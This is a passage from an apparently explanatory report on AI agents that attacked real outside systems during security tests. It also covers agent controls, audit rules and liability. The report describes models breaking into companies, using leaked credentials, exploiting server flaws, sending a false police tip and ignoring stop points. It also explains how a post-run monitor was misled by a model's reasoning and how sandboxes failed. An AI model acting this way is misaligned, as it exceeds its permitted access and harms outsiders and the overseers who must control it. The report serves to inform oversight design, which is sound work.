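In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally disabled its target, which made the task impossible. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model tried to leave the task eight times. The test didn't let it leave, so it looked for other ways to finish and attacked an outsider's machine. Anthropic discovered this about seven months later.

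Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Its Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into an unnamed company during a test with Irregular. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model changed some of that company's internal systems. Shepparton News quotes Meta as blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular and saying that Meta was investigating. In The News, Irregular said that this was the problem Anthropic had already disclosed, that no issues remained open, and that it was writing guidance on running such tests securely. In the letter, the senator's office also questions how Meta authorises tests with reduced safeguards, a decision Irregular didn't make for Meta.

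Google later confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during an Irregular test. Willison (2026) quotes a report that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. The owners of those credentials had not given anyone permission to use them.

### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

The cases Anthropic disclosed on 9 October were milder, and most were unrelated to hacking tests. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, then exploited a flaw in the server to finish its calculations. In two other cases, Mythos 5 used access tokens to get public data that government agencies charge for.

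On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. It was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions banned logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

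Anthropic considers the impact of these cases minimal. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company still restricted live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. The company dropped some public tests or moved them offline, and says its new blocking tools stopped every reported case when it tested them.

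The US government now requires AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Previously, the companies decided whether to do so.

### Faulty set-up or poor judgement

Anthropic at first described its July cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The models had received false information about the internet and no limits on their targets. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 case with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

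OpenAI's findings suggest that the set-up also contributed to the models' tendency to attack outside systems. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. In preliminary experiments, that tendency fell by a factor of up to 100 or more when OpenAI used the instructions and harness from its commercial products.

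By September, Anthropic had changed its view and blamed *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and *recklessness*, a willingness to do harm in order to finish the task. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the history of the run, were much more likely to recognise a real system. When researchers strengthened the signs that the internet was real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

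The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July, because it carried on in most reruns from that part of the test. OpenAI's agents had the same access and similar instructions, yet some joined the attack and others refused, so the set-up can't fully explain their behaviour.

Britain's AISI deliberately gave agents internet access for a hacking test. On 28 July, it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during the test. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. Schneier calls this "genie behavior", meaning that a request is fulfilled in a way the requester never intended. But Pinsent Masons notes that AISI hadn't told the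 agents what they were forbidden to do online, so even in this case the effect of the model's judgement can't be separated from that of the missing instructions.

Both explanations seem right, but how much each one explains varies by model. Clear instructions would probably have stopped Opus 4.7 in many runs but done less to stop Mythos 5. In a simulated test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is still high for a tool that an auditor might run hundreds of times.

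Anthropic believes that properly sealing the environment off from the internet would have prevented all four of its cases. Auditors often can't do this, because the purpose of the audit may be to attack a system that is connected to other systems. Judgement and instructions therefore matter more in a live audit than they did in these tests.

### Four ways to control an agent

The company with the invoice assistant could control an auditing agent in four ways, and would probably combine them:

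| Control | What it can stop | Main cost | A decision about the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Any step that a person recognises as wrong | Constant attention | A tester reads each planted invoice before the agent sends it |
| Approval at set points | Serious steps that people listed in advance | Waiting, and the risk of an incomplete list | The agent finds a supplier's password in an old email, and the tester forbids it to log in |
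| Technical limits on targets | Contact with anything outside the list | Less realism and more preparation | The company lets test messages go only to the auditor's mailbox |
| Monitoring with a stop switch | Further damage after the first warning | Staff on call and interrupted tests | The agent starts copying real bank details, and the person on call ends the run |

*Approval of each action* suited AISI's guided audit of its cloud platform, where one researcher worked beside one agent. It becomes impractical when tools act faster. Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Reviewing 20,000 actions at ten seconds each would take about 56 hours, and the reviewer would probably be approving them by habit long before the end.

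A second model can do some of this reading. OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. Anthropic's equivalent would have blocked two of its three main cases.

*Approval at set points* takes much less time, but someone has to make sure the agent stops. Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of an online form, but the model submitted it several times because it predicted that one more confirmation page would appear. The harness could have enforced the pause by holding the request until a person approved it. Another precaution, prompted by the "GO" message at OpenAI, is to send approvals through a channel that agents can't write to. Otherwise an agent may accept permission from another agent that has no authority to give it.

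*Technical limits* work, if they hold, whatever the agent thinks it is allowed to do. Irregular's were missing, and OpenAI's failed because the sandbox could reach a service with internet access. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

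An agent with access to a company's mail server could still delete the mail, so Anthropic wants prompts to state the permitted actions as well as the permitted targets. It also wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." If somebody has misconfigured the network, that instruction still applies, even though the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false. Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for solutions outside the permitted targets.

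OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But staff also have to act on an alert, and in June they let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff who respond to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. AISI contained its own incident about an hour after discovering it.

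A monitor can also make the same mistake as the agent it watches. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reviews runs after they end, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. The malicious package was online for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it in that time.

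### Whether an autonomous test satisfies the rules

If a company needs an audit to satisfy a regulator or customer, a test by an AI agent might not count.

PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, has separate requirements for vulnerability scans and penetration tests. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, requires scans at least every three months, and an approved scanning company must carry out the external ones. Automated tools can do most of the scanning. It also requires a penetration test at least once a year and after significant changes. The tester may be an employee but must be qualified and organisationally independent. The accompanying guidance describes penetration testing as a highly manual process.

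A qualified tester could therefore use an agent for much of a PCI penetration test. A company that submitted an agent's report with no tester responsible for it would struggle to show that it had met the requirement.

British schemes also approve companies and people. CREST, an industry body, accredits testing companies and examines individual testers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs CHECK, a scheme for testing government and other important systems. Under CHECK, an approved company works under a qualified team leader. An AI tool can help such a team, but using one doesn't make a company or its staff qualified.

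The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has the strictest rules of the four. Since January 2025, it has required financial institutions selected by regulators to undergo *threat-led penetration testing*, normally at least every three years. Testers imitate real attackers against live production systems, and the regulator must validate the scope. Detailed rules from 2025 require an external team to include a manager with at least five years' relevant experience and two more testers with at least two years each, so an agent can't fill any of these posts.

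These rules mostly cover who is responsible for the test, with much less on who or what performs each step. They allow a test in which an agent does nearly all the attacking and a qualified person is accountable for it, but they don't specify how closely that person has to supervise the agent.

### Who answers for damage

A contract between a client and an auditor can settle who pays if the test damages the client's systems, but it can't bind an outsider whose system an AI agent attacks by mistake. That outsider could complain about the auditor, the client or the company that made the model, and each might blame another.

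Meta attributed its case to Irregular's misconfiguration. Anthropic used the same testing company but wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a commitment to improve its procedures but doesn't establish who is legally liable.

Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate if a victim files a criminal complaint, and must bring charges if an offence plausibly took place. But a conviction could be difficult because nobody had ordered the attacks in these cases, and the main British and American offences of unauthorised access generally require a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised.

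A civil negligence claim doesn't require intent. A court would probably ask whether the people running the test took reasonable care, for instance by checking the network, stating the scope and acting on alerts. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the test continue and the missing limits in Anthropic's prompts would both be relevant evidence.

DORA addresses part of the problem in advance by requiring external testers to carry professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. The financial institution remains responsible for complying with the regulation. An auditor of the invoice assistant could similarly name in the contract who may stop the agent, who will notify a supplier if the agent enters the supplier's systems, and whose insurance pays.
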